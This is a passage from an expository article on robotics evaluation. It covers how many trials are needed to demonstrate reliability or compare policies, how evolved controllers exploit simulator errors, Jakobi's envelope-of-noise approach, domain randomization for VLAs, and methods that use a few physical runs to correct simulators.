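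High reliability takes a long time to demonstrate. To show a success rate of at least 99.9 percent with the same confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene, that takes 100 hours. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. A tester who planned for 3,000 and extends the test only after seeing a failure also lowers that confidence, because a controller that fails once in a thousand runs now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 percent to nearly 8.

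These calculations assume that the trials are independent and fairly represent the conditions in which the robot will work. The second condition is much harder to meet. For example, a controller might succeed in 99 percent of its trials by day and always fail at night, an extreme version of what the Sussex group saw. It would have a better than even chance of passing 60 daytime trials without a failure. The formula would then give a failure rate of no more than 4.9 percent, but in round-the-clock use the controller would fail about half the time.

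The formula is correct for daytime use, but more daytime trials would make the tester more confident only about daytime reliability. Sixty runs on one afternoon sample small variations in the robot's position and movement 60 times, but they sample the weather, the state of the floor and the habits of the person who sets up the scene only once. Spreading the same 60 trials over several days and rooms would be a better test of the robot's reliability, although the calculation would be the same.

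Trials can also fail to be independent. If a battery runs down during a session, a motor warms up, or a gripper wears, several failures can have the same cause. An average can also hide a weak spot. In Jakobi's 200 trials, three of the five failures came from the same starting position.

### Telling two policies apart

Researchers who work with learned policies usually want to know which of two policies is better, but most run too few trials to tell. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give 10 to 60 trials as typical for one evaluation setting. Trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene after every run and large networks take a long time to produce actions. With so few trials, one policy can easily win by chance. If two policies each succeed half of the time and each is run ten times, their totals will differ by four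 or more successes about 12 percent of the time.

A standard approximation shows how many trials a comparison needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, each policy needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. Fifty trials per policy are enough to tell 37 percent from 64 percent. To tell 50 percent from 60 takes about 385 trials per policy, and to tell 50 from 55 takes about 1,560. A ten-point improvement would matter to anyone using the robot, but a typical hardware experiment would probably miss it.

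An ordinary significance test is invalid if experimenters try to save effort by running a few trials, checking the result, and continuing only if the difference isn't yet significant. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, so five evenly spaced checks raise the risk from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results by design. In STEP, the sequential test that Snyder and colleagues propose, the tester first sets the acceptable risk of a false alarm and the maximum number of trials. After each pair of runs, one per policy, the tester applies a rule computed in advance to the number of successes for each policy and the number of pairs so far. Depending on the result, the tester declares either policy better or continues testing. The rule keeps the total risk of a false alarm below the chosen limit, whenever the test stops and whatever the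 true success rates are.

The test ends early when one policy is much better, but if the two are nearly equal, the trials may run out before it reaches a decision. In that case, the tester learns that there were too few trials to tell the policies apart. STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It also assumes that trials are independent and drawn from a fixed set of conditions, so it does not correct for testing only by day.

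### Toyota's 1,800 trials

Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) carried out one of the most careful hardware evaluations of learned policies in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. A large behavior model, or LBM, is a policy trained on demonstrations of many different tasks. The team tested whether an LBM fine-tuned on one task does that task better than a policy trained on it alone. The tasks ranged from turning a mug upright to slicing an apple and installing a bicycle's brake rotor.

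The team ran 1,800 trials on physical robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. It grouped the trials into bundles in which each policy ran once from the same starting scene, in random order, and the operator did not know which policy was in control. To restore the scene between runs, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image laid over it. The random order spreads gradual changes, such as in the lighting, across all the policies, and blinding keeps the operator from favoring a policy with easier setups or more generous scores.

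Even so, 50 trials were often too few to show which policy was better on a single task. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned LBM had a statistically reliable advantage in two of three cases under normal conditions and two of five under altered conditions. On five long tasks that were absent from the model's original training, success rates differed reliably on only two. The fine-tuned LBM had a clear advantage when the tasks were pooled, which supports the team's general conclusion, but a user can't tell from the pooled result which policy to choose for a particular task.

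To get more information from the same runs, the team divided each long task into milestones, such as grasping the apple, and recorded the fraction that the robot reached. On this measure of progress, the fine-tuned LBM was reliably better on four of the five long tasks. If both policies nearly always fail to complete the last step, their success rates are similar, although one may get much further than the other. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies this idea to sequential testing, with a method that can stop early based on progress scores as well as on success or failure. Progress scores are useful to researchers who want to improve a policy, but they are a poor substitute for success rates when a user needs the task completed.

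The trials also had sources of error that significance tests cannot remove. Second reviewers rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 recorded runs, including some from earlier rounds, and found a 2.3 percent discrepancy in the verdicts on success. Mistakes at that rate hardly matter when comparing success rates of 40 and 70 percent, but they would prevent anyone from showing that a robot succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, however many trials they ran.

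After the evaluation, the LBM team found that it had scaled some training data wrongly, which may have lowered the scores of the model without fine-tuning. The fault was part of what the trials measured, like the disconnected touch sensors at Sussex. The results also apply to particular sets of trained weights. Training the same design again from a different random start would produce a different controller, and the statistical intervals do not cover that variation.

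The team puts more weight on the comparisons than on the success rates. It deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half of the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. Every score would have been lower with a broader range of starting positions and higher with more demonstrations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on many tasks helps, but it wasn't designed to establish whether any of these policies is reliable enough to deploy.

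### Rankings, and trials at many sites

Smaller evaluations often rank policies that the data cannot separate. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on seven tabletop tasks with a two-armed robot. All the success rates on the physical robot are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests 20 trials per task, or 140 per policy. X-VLA averaged 65.7 percent and π0.5 averaged 63.6, which would be a difference of three trials out of 140. π0 averaged 53.6 percent, and the other three policies stayed below 8. The trials easily separate the top three policies from the bottom three, but they provide almost no evidence about whether X-VLA or π0.5 is better.

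Wang and colleagues point out that hardware rankings are hard to repeat, because small changes in where an object lies or how the hand touches it can change the outcome of a run. They therefore argue for moving most of the testing into a simulator matched to the real setup. However, rankings can change between two small experiments even if nothing went wrong in either. If two policies are equally good, their order should reverse about half of the time.

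Another response is to spread the trials across many places. In RoboArena, evaluators at different laboratories compare policies in pairs without knowing which is which. Toyota did nearly the opposite, holding the scene as constant as possible so that a difference in results would reflect the policies and not the setup. Rooms, lighting and objects vary between sites, which adds noise, so more runs are needed to detect a given difference. But a policy that has adapted to one laboratory's lighting is less likely to rank first.

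## How can a controller evolved in a crude simulation work on a real robot?

Most evolutionary roboticists evolved controllers in simulation to avoid slow physical trials. In 1992, Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He argued that real dynamics are hard to simulate and that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they seem to measure. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) quotes this warning and tests whether a simulation based on careful measurements can avoid the failure.

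Evolved controllers can come to depend on bugs in the simulator, a problem that handwritten programs mostly avoid. A programmer is unlikely to write a program that needs a bug they have never noticed, but selection keeps whatever scores well, and a controller that exploits a bug may score very well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects firsthand accounts of such cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator calculated motion in time steps, and its errors built up when body parts moved quickly. Creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies gained free energy from those errors and moved through the water at high speed.

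Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their undersides sank into the floor between time steps, the simulator pushed them back out, and the resulting vibration moved them quickly across the ground.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such exploitation happens but not how often. Some of the cases also come from faulty scoring rather than a faulty simulator. When Sims rewarded speed over land, he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, as a real body of that shape would.

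### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi and colleagues built a detailed simulation of the small Khepera robot by measuring how its motors and sensors behaved and fitting equations to the results. They then evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp, with three levels of random noise in the simulation: none, the amount they had measured on the robot, and twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level. They then copied the resulting controllers to a Khepera and judged by eye, on a scale of ten, how closely the robot's behavior matched the simulation.

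The ten controllers evolved with the measured level of noise gave the closest match, averaging 7.9, compared with 5.9 for those evolved without noise and 6.1 for those evolved with double noise. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but the team awarded the scores itself and does not describe hiding the noise level from the judges. In every case the robot behaved at least somewhat as it had in simulation, which is better than Brooks predicted. The team points out that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots.

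One controller evolved in a simulation without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the simulated room forever. The physical robot's turns varied each time, so its course drifted, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit things.

A light-seeker evolved with double noise had the opposite problem. It had one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were only just lit and did not give the network enough input to drive both wheels at once. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised the readings enough to move the robot forward. Without the extra noise, the real Khepera jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. A controller can therefore evolve to depend on extra noise, so adding it is not simply a safety margin.

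Even at the right strength, simulated noise can be unrealistic. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, found that the readings of two real light sensors an inch apart often rose and fell together. The correlation was 85 percent when the bulb was two feet away and 5 percent when it was one foot away. Meeden evolved controllers in simulation to face a light, with or without a noise component shared between sensors, and then continued their evolution on a physical Khepera robot. The controllers that started with shared noise reached an average final fitness of 0.795, compared with 0.763 for the others. The gain was small, and it was clear at only one of the two noise levels tested.

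### Making the rest of the simulation unreliable

Measuring everything soon becomes impractical. Mataric and Cliff argued that for more complex robots, an accurate simulation might take so long to build or run that it saved no time. In response, Jakobi proposed the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis in 1997, which holds that an inaccurate and incomplete simulation can still be useful if it varies at random in the right way.

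The designer first chooses a few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. Jakobi calls these the base set, and the simulation models them roughly. Anything else in the simulation that a controller could use but that has no basis in reality is an implementation aspect. Some are deliberate shortcuts, while others are easy to miss. For example, the designer may know only that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulation still has to return a specific value, and if it always returns 7, a controller can evolve to depend on that value.

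Jakobi argues that a controller will transfer if it relies only on the base set and also tolerates the errors in the model of the base set. A designer can't easily check this by reading the network, so the scoring has to enforce it. Each controller's fitness is an average over several trials:

fitness = [score(b₁, m₁) + score(b₂, m₂) + … + score(bₙ, mₙ)] / n,

where bᵢ stands for the settings of the base set in trial i and mᵢ for the settings of the implementation aspects. The program draws both at random before every trial. It varies m so widely that the only practicable strategy is to ignore it. It varies b slightly, by about as much as the designer thinks the model could be wrong. A controller that needs a particular m does well in some trials and badly in others, so it loses to one that does well in all of them.

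The settings have to change between trials, not only during them. The double-noise light-seeker met the same strength of noise in every trial, so it could safely rely on that noise. If the strength had varied between trials, this controller would have stalled in the quiet ones and lost fitness. Jakobi still adds sensor noise during each trial, because real sensors have it, but recommends varying its level from trial to trial.

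Jakobi also relaxed the definition of success in 1997. The robot only had to do its task, whereas in 1995 the team had scored how closely the robot's behavior matched the simulation.

### A maze made of two corridors

In Jakobi's first test of the method, a Khepera drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze and passed through a beam of light from the left or the right. At the junction it had to turn toward the side the light had come from, so the network needed some form of memory.

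The simulation took about 300 lines of code and contained no T-maze. The simulated robot drove down a straight corridor. After a set distance, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor and turned it 90 degrees to face the wall. This works because the Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in a real T-maze they detect the same thing as in an endless straight corridor.

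The exception is the junction, where the simulated robot has a solid wall behind it but the real robot has the opening it has just come through. Jakobi treated this stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, making it produce maximum sensor readings in some trials, low readings in others, and random readings in others. A controller that used those readings to choose its turn would therefore have been unreliable.

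The program also drew the following settings before each trial:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Side the light came from | left or right |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead |
| Error in wheel speed | up to 1 cm per second either way |

The last row belongs to the base set. It made the simulated robot curve when it would otherwise have driven straight, so a controller had to correct its course as it drove. For the same reason, the program slightly changed the distances at which the infrared sensors began to respond and at which they reached their maximum.

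A controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials of 15 simulated seconds each. The score was the distance traveled plus a bonus of 100 for the correct turn. Evolution consistently produced good networks within about 1,000 generations. This took four hours of computing, while the same trials on a robot would have taken more than 17 months.

Jakobi copied a typical network to a real Khepera and ran it 60 times in a row, 20 times in each of three corridor widths. It succeeded every time, even in a corridor 11 cm wide, which was narrower than any in the simulation. However, 60 successes do not rule out a failure rate of nearly 5 percent.

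### A triangle under flickering lights

In Jakobi's second test, the Sussex gantry robot had to steer toward a white triangle rather than a white square under the flashing lamps that had caused the 1994 controllers to fail.

The flicker would have been very hard to model accurately, so Jakobi relied on a few facts about the camera image, whose pixels have 16 possible brightness values. Under the flashing lamps, a pixel showing the black wall nearly always has a value from 0 to 13, and a pixel showing a white shape has a value of 14 or 15. A pixel showing the floor or ceiling can have any value.

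Before each trial, the program chose whether the exact values would change with time, change as the robot turned, or stay constant. A successful controller therefore had to use the difference between the ranges and could not rely on any pattern within them. The gantry's mirror was slightly warped and its rails stuck, so the program also tilted the simulated view, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and varied how sluggishly the robot responded to commands.

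Under the flashing lamps, the evolved controller succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi's body blocked the light during maintenance of the rails. In two others, the robot had found the triangle and was moving toward it when time ran out.

This is a much better result than the 1994 controllers achieved, but the successful experiments used a different kind of network and a new encoding as well as a different simulation. Jakobi had started with the same kind of network and the same evolutionary algorithm as in 1994, and repeated runs produced no reliable controller.

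### Eight legs and sixteen motors

Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) describes controllers evolved in simulation for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. Such a robot's legs can clash, slip or pull against each other, which seems hard to capture in a crude simulation. Jakobi left out most of these difficulties on the grounds that a robot that walks well never gets into them, so the simulation had to be accurate only for successful walking.

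It calculated the speed of each side of the robot from the movement of its four legs:

v = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + c₄d₄,

where dᵢ is the distance that leg i moves in the direction that pushes the robot forward, negative if it moves the other way, and cᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the closer the leg is to the ground. Suppose two legs at c = 0.8 each push by 0.1, while two legs at c = 0.2 each swing back by 0.1. The side then moves 0.08 − 0.02 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.12.

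The formula is physically wrong, since a leg in the air cannot slow a robot down. But a controller maximizes v by keeping each leg low while it pushes and high while it swings back, and the formula is close enough for a robot that walks like this. Controllers also lost points if the robot became unstable or dragged its belly.

Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers worked on the physical robot. The robot walked around, turned away from objects and backed off when it bumped into something. Jakobi gives no trial counts and calls the claim a "bald statement of fact". The simulation had no random variation between trials, because Jakobi judged its model of successful walking to be close enough without it. The result therefore supports modeling only what success requires, but provides no evidence about the envelope of noise.

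In an early version of the program, a bug applied the penalty for instability more or less at random, but controllers evolved with that version still walked well on the robot. This may mean that the method tolerates such errors, or that the penalty was unnecessary. A more serious limitation is that the model no longer applies once a leg slips or catches on something, so success in this simulation provides little evidence about how the robot would recover from a stumble.

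### What the designer has to get right

A controller that uses only what the simulation gets roughly right and tolerates the remaining errors will transfer almost by definition. Evidence is needed on whether a designer can reliably produce such controllers. Jakobi presents the hypothesis as a method to judge by its results, not as a claim that a single experiment could refute.

Jakobi acknowledges that the hardest part of making the implementation aspects unreliable is identifying them. Designers can fix or randomize the flaws they know about, but any they miss stay the same in every trial, so selection does nothing to discourage controllers from using them. Even if Sims had varied the size of the pool and the strength of the creatures' muscles, the twitching swimmers might still have won, because the faulty calculation of motion would have stayed the same.

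The physical evidence also comes from very few controllers. The T-maze trials tested one network and the 200 gantry trials another. Jakobi did not repeat either experiment without the variation, or with variation only during trials, so the results don't show how much the variation contributed. The 1995 light-seeker illustrates why steady noise is dangerous, but it is a single case.

Meeden raises a different objection, that a controller limited to the features the designer selected cannot use helpful ones the designer overlooked. Jakobi's method excludes the kind of accidental room features that had made controllers fragile on the Sussex gantry, but it also excludes any that might have made them better.

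### How much variation can evolution take?

Jakobi's guidelines ask for enough variation to make controllers robust, but not so much that no good controller evolves. They don't say how to find that level. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, propose a way to measure it. They evaluate the whole population twice, with new random variation each time, and compare the two rankings:

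IV = the average of |r₁ − r₂| / (s − 1),

where r₁ and r₂ are a controller's ranks in the two evaluations and s is the size of the population. If the variation has no effect on the ranking, the impact of variation, IV, is 0. If the ranking is pure luck, IV is about 0.333, because two ranks drawn at random differ on average by about a third of the range.

Carvalho and Nolfi evolved controllers for five simulated robots that had to hop or walk. They first varied the robots' joint angles at the start of each trial, typically by about 6 degrees. They rescaled IV into a signal, where 0 percent means pure luck and 100 percent means the variation has no effect. The signal was 25 percent for a one-legged hopper and only 3 percent for a humanoid. The hopper and three other robots still evolved effective movement, but the humanoids failed to walk. When they reduced the variation to less than 2 degrees,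 most of the humanoid runs succeeded.

Evolution can therefore make progress even when luck strongly affects the scores. Carvalho and Nolfi treat a high IV as a reason to reduce the variation, or to run more trials per controller, only if the controllers have also stopped improving. Running more trials helped three of the robots, made no clear difference to the fourth and made the fifth worse, perhaps because averaging favors mediocre but dependable gaits.

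In Carvalho and Nolfi's study, which was run entirely in simulation, the robots coped much better with random errors in every motor command than with varied starting postures, probably because they could correct the errors as they went along. This is compatible with Jakobi's preference for variation between trials, because Carvalho and Nolfi measured how much variation evolution can tolerate, whereas Jakobi wanted to know which kind of variation produces controllers that transfer to real robots.

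### From evolved controllers to trained networks

Twenty years after Jakobi's experiments, researchers were using the same idea to train large neural networks. They called it domain randomization, which means training a policy in simulations whose properties vary at random so that the policy works in all of them. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea back at least to Jakobi's hypothesis.

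Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on hundreds of thousands of crude computer-generated pictures to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. Every surface had a random color or pattern, the lights moved, and up to ten irrelevant objects lay on the table. The camera's position also varied, but only within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm. This is much the same division as Jakobi's, with wide variation in the surface patterns, which the network had to ignore, and little in the viewpoint, which affects where an object appears in the image.

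The network's estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average on 480 photographs of a real table, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. The network evidently did not treat the real world as "just another variation", which Tobin and colleagues had hoped enough variety in training would achieve. Its estimates were still accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in a cluttered scene. When the team removed parts of the method one at a time, random noise in the images was the only part whose removal made no difference.

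In 2019, OpenAI applied domain randomization to a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. A program widened the range of each simulated property as the policy improved, so engineers did not have to guess how far each one should vary, though they still had to choose which properties to vary.

### Which kinds of variation help a VLA?

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (March 2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues reported the comparison that Jakobi's experiments lacked. They trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model (VLA), on simulated demonstrations alone, varying different properties in each version. Each version had 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks. They then ran more than 10,000 trials on physical two-armed robots, including trials with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter.

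The table gives success rates on the physical robots, in percent. In these versions, the simulator drew new settings once per demonstration.

| Varied in training | Ring bell | Place cup | Hammer block | Stack bowls | Lift two bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Clutter on the table | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
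| Background | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 26.6 |
| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

Most of these rates come from 260 trials each, so gaps of a few points mean little. On the bottle task, for example, varying the camera position produced 42 successes and varying the table height produced 40. The overall pattern is much clearer. Varying the table height alone raised the average from 7.2 to 26.6 percent, and varying everything raised it to 37.8 percent.

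The two most useful kinds of variation were also very small. The table moved up or down by at most 3 cm and the camera by at most 1 cm. Jin and colleagues suggest that such changes strengthen the connection between what the policy sees and how it moves. The changes may also help because nobody can set up a real camera and table exactly as in the simulator, so a policy trained on only one arrangement will reach slightly too high or too far. In Jakobi's terms, these changes made the policy tolerate errors in the base set.

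Another result seems to contradict Jakobi. When Jin and colleagues changed the camera position at every step of a demonstration instead of once per demonstration, the average success rate rose from 20.8 to 26.7 percent. The same change for backgrounds raised it from 15.4 to 21.0 percent, and for lighting it made little difference. The results probably differ from Jakobi's because the controllers learn differently. An evolved controller gains fitness if it finds a use for steady noise, whereas the VLA learned by copying demonstrated movements, and a flickering background does not help it predict those movements. Changing the background at every step also produces thousands of different backgrounds from the same 100 demonstrations. Jin and colleagues did not change the table height during a demonstration because that would have disrupted the task.

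Realism still mattered, even with all five kinds of variation. With the crudest graphics, the average success rate fell from 37.8 to 15.2 percent. This counts against the strongest form of Jakobi's claim, that a simulation's accuracy does not matter as long as good controllers can evolve in it. Unrealistic physics mattered less. With almost no friction and gravity at about half a percent of its normal strength, the average success rate was still about 30 percent. Many of these movements may depend more on where objects are than on how they slide or fall.

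Jin and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in simulation. This raised the average success rate on the robots from 5.6 to 33.4 percent without added variation in the simulator, and to 42.8 percent with it. The policy could have learned to exploit errors in the unvaried simulator, as evolution did in Sims's work, but on these tasks any such effect was much smaller than the benefit of training.

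### Good training can be a weak test

These experiments show that random variation is useful in training. They do not establish whether success in a randomized simulation is good evidence that a policy will work on a robot. Such a test measures how often the policy succeeds across the variations the designer included. Running more simulated trials makes that number more precise, but does not bring it closer to the success rate on the robot. If the policy was trained in the same simulator, it may also have adapted to errors that the test repeats.

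Failures in a randomized test are more informative than successes. If a policy fails whenever the tablecloth changes, engineers can learn without using a robot that it depends on the tablecloth. But a policy that succeeds with a thousand tablecloths may still depend on something that was the same in every trial.

Jin and colleagues also tested their policies in simulation, under variations that had not occurred in training. For the policies trained with all five kinds of variation, the simulated success rates were close to the real ones on three tasks: 65 and 63 percent for stacking bowls, 54 and 50 for ringing the bell, and 44 and 41 for placing the cup. The simulated rates were much higher than the real ones for lifting two bottles (52 and 24 percent) and hammering the block (49 and 12). The hammering policy therefore did slightly better than the cup-placing policy in simulation but much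 worse on the real robot.

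## Can a few physical trials show where a simulator is wrong?

Only physical trials exposed the hammering policy's weakness, but physical trials are slow. Roboticists have therefore looked for ways to use a few trials to judge how far to trust a simulator. Evolutionary roboticists used them to steer evolution away from the simulator's errors or to repair the simulator. Researchers who test learned policies now use them to correct a success rate measured in simulation.

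### Mapping the errors of one simulator

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured the reality gap of a small four-legged robot. Each of its eight motors followed a sine wave, and the whole gait was determined by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the posture around which the legs swung and one for the size of the swing. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

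The team first evolved gaits in simulation ten times, using the ordinary method. The winning gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the robot, where results varied widely.

Because the controller had only two parameters, the team could then map almost every possible gait, with 5,500 runs on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The physical runs added up to more than 15 hours of movement. The simulator's map had four main regions of fast gaits, and the robot's map had one, which overlapped with part of one simulated region. Many gaits in the overlap covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as gaits tuned by hand, and they looked much the same in both. In another region, gaits that were excellent in simulation barely worked on the robot.

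Mouret and colleagues attribute much of the gap to slipping feet, which the simulator modeled poorly, and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly. They hypothesize that the highest-scoring simulated gaits tend to exploit badly modeled physics, as Sims's swimmers did, but that the simulator is accurate for some other gaits that are still good. If so, a method can leave the simulator unchanged and restrict evolution to the gaits it models well.

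### The transferability approach

The three researchers had proposed such a method, the transferability approach, in 2010. It relies on a simulation-to-reality disparity, a number that measures how differently a controller behaves in simulation and on the robot. For the quadruped, they compared the two paths of the robot's body:

D = ‖r₁ − s₁‖² + ‖r₂ − s₂‖² + … + ‖r_T − s_T‖²,

where r_t is the position of the body's center on the physical robot at moment t, and s_t is its position in the simulator. If the paths are identical, D is zero. Comparing only the distances covered would be simpler, but a robot can cover the same distance by moving in a different way.

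Measuring D requires a physical run, so the approach estimates it for all other controllers with a surrogate model, a cheap formula fitted to the few measurements available. The model's input is a description of the behavior in simulation. For the quadruped, this was the distance covered, the average height of the body and the robot's final heading. The estimate is a weighted average of the measured disparities, in which similar behaviors count more. A common version is

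estimated D = (D₁/d₁² + D₂/d₂² + … + Dₙ/dₙ²) / (1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + … + 1/dₙ²),

where dᵢ is the difference between the new behavior's description and that of tested behavior i. Suppose one tested gait has a disparity of 10 and lies at a distance of 1 from the new gait, while another has a disparity of 50 and lies at a distance of 3. The estimate is (10 + 50/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 14, close to the disparity of the more similar gait.

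The algorithm then selects controllers for long distance in simulation and low estimated disparity. It keeps the two measures separate and favors controllers that no other controller beats on both, so the population contains a range of compromises, from fast gaits that the simulator probably gets wrong to slower ones that it probably gets right. At the end, the experimenter sets a minimum level of transferability and takes the fastest controller above it.

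The population had 40 controllers and evolved for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the team picked the controller that differed most from the rest of the population, ran it on the robot, and added the result to the surrogate model, for a total of about ten physical runs. The physical runs therefore tested faster gaits as evolution moved toward them.

Mouret and colleagues argue that a few physical runs can predict where the simulator is wrong more easily than how far each gait will carry the real robot. To predict distance, they say, a model would have to learn the physics of a walking robot from those few runs. A simple rule may be enough to predict that the simulator is wrong. For example, some simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a model could learn to distrust any gait in which the body rises above a certain height.

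### How well did it work?

The team compared the approach with several alternatives, running each at least ten times. The alternatives included evolution directly on the robot, with 20 physical runs; evolution in simulation alone; evolution in simulation followed by ten steps of adjustment on the robot; and surrogate models of the distance itself.

Gaits from the transferability approach went significantly farther on the robot than any others, and nearly as far as they had in simulation. Adjusting simulated gaits on the robot helped, but they still did much worse than the transferability gaits. Gaits evolved with surrogate models of distance were better than those from simulation alone, but not significantly better than those evolved on the robot. Evolving on the robot used about twice as many physical runs as the transferability approach.

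The task was easy, as Mouret and colleagues acknowledge, because the controller had two parameters and many settings worked well. The approach also missed the robot's best gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm. It rejects gaits that the simulator models badly, even if they work well in reality.

The team reports similar results from a second experiment, based on Jakobi's T-maze. In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues (2013) applied the approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. A humanoid is a harder case because small irregularities in its steps can make it fall.

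### When the description misses the cause

The surrogate model can fail if the description of the behavior omits whatever causes the gap. Suppose the simulated floor has too much grip. Two gaits might match in distance, height and heading in simulation, although only one pushes off hard enough to slip on a real floor. The model treats them as the same behavior, so if the other gait succeeds in a physical run, the model predicts that the one that slips will succeed too. The designer would have to add something to the description that separates the gaits, such as the force on the feet, because more physical runs would not solve the problem.

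Mouret and colleagues criticize Jakobi's method for giving no general rule about what to randomize. Their approach leaves a similar decision to the designer, who chooses the description and the measure of disparity. They say the best measure depends heavily on the task and the simulator. But a physical run, unlike randomization, can reveal a large disparity that nobody expected.

The approach also fails if the simulator models none of the good behaviors accurately, because the only gaits available are then poor or untrustworthy. Its ten or so runs provide little evidence of the final gait's reliability, because they test different controllers, most of which are later discarded during evolution.

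### Repairing the simulator

Physical runs can also show how to change the simulator. *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) presents the estimation-exploration algorithm, which alternates between two evolutionary searches. The estimation phase evolves candidate simulators, scoring each by how well it reproduces all the physical runs so far. The exploration phase evolves the next test to carry out on the robot.

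In the general form of the algorithm, a good test is one for which the surviving simulators predict different results. If three simulators predict that a gait will carry the robot one meter, running that gait will probably not help choose among them. If they predict 0.2, 1 and 2 meters for another gait, a single run should rule out at least one.

Bongard and Lipson used a simpler rule for their walking robot, a quadruped whose neural network had 68 weights. They ran the gait that went farthest in the best current simulator, and relied on a fresh random population in each cycle to produce varied gaits. Each candidate simulator had its own values for the masses of nine body parts and the delays of eight sensors. The algorithm scored each simulator by comparing its sensor readings with the robot's. It used a measure based on rolling averages, because tiny differences between two walking robots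 soon make their readings diverge too much for a direct comparison to be useful.

Before any repair to the simulator, the robot went about half as far as its simulated counterpart. After about five cycles, each with one run on the robot, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Bongard and Lipson conclude that successful transfer becomes possible after three or four runs. In a separate test, they moved an evolved controller to a robot that had lost a lower leg and continued evolving it on that robot. This took about 3,000 runs and recovered only about 70 percent of the original performance, although a missing leg is a different and probably harder problem than wrong masses and delays.

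However, the "robot" in these experiments was a second simulation with altered masses and delays. It differed from the first only in properties that the algorithm could adjust, so the algorithm's search space always included a correct simulator. *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* (Buckingham and Bongard, 2017) describes a later project in which Bongard and others used the idea on a physical robot. The robot evolved a simulation of itself, used it to find fast gaits, and revised it after damage to find a new way to move.

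The algorithm estimated the sensor delays well in all 50 repetitions of the 2005 experiment, but it got most of the masses wrong. Some properties barely affect the data. For instance, a touch sensor on a leg that always drags along the ground fires constantly, so its delay hardly changes its readings. The gaits transferred anyway, so a simulator can be useful for one task even when some of its values are wrong. But the wrong masses could matter if the robot later had to carry something or jump.

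A missing property is a more serious problem. If a loose joint causes the gap between simulation and reality but the algorithm can change only masses and delays, it will look for masses that reproduce the effect of a loose joint in the gaits tried so far. Those masses may not reproduce it in the next gait. Bongard and Lipson also describe a failure from later experiments called disengagement, in which selection stalls because a test is so difficult that every candidate simulator reproduces it equally badly. One remedy is to set that test aside until the simulators have improved.

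### Back to Reality

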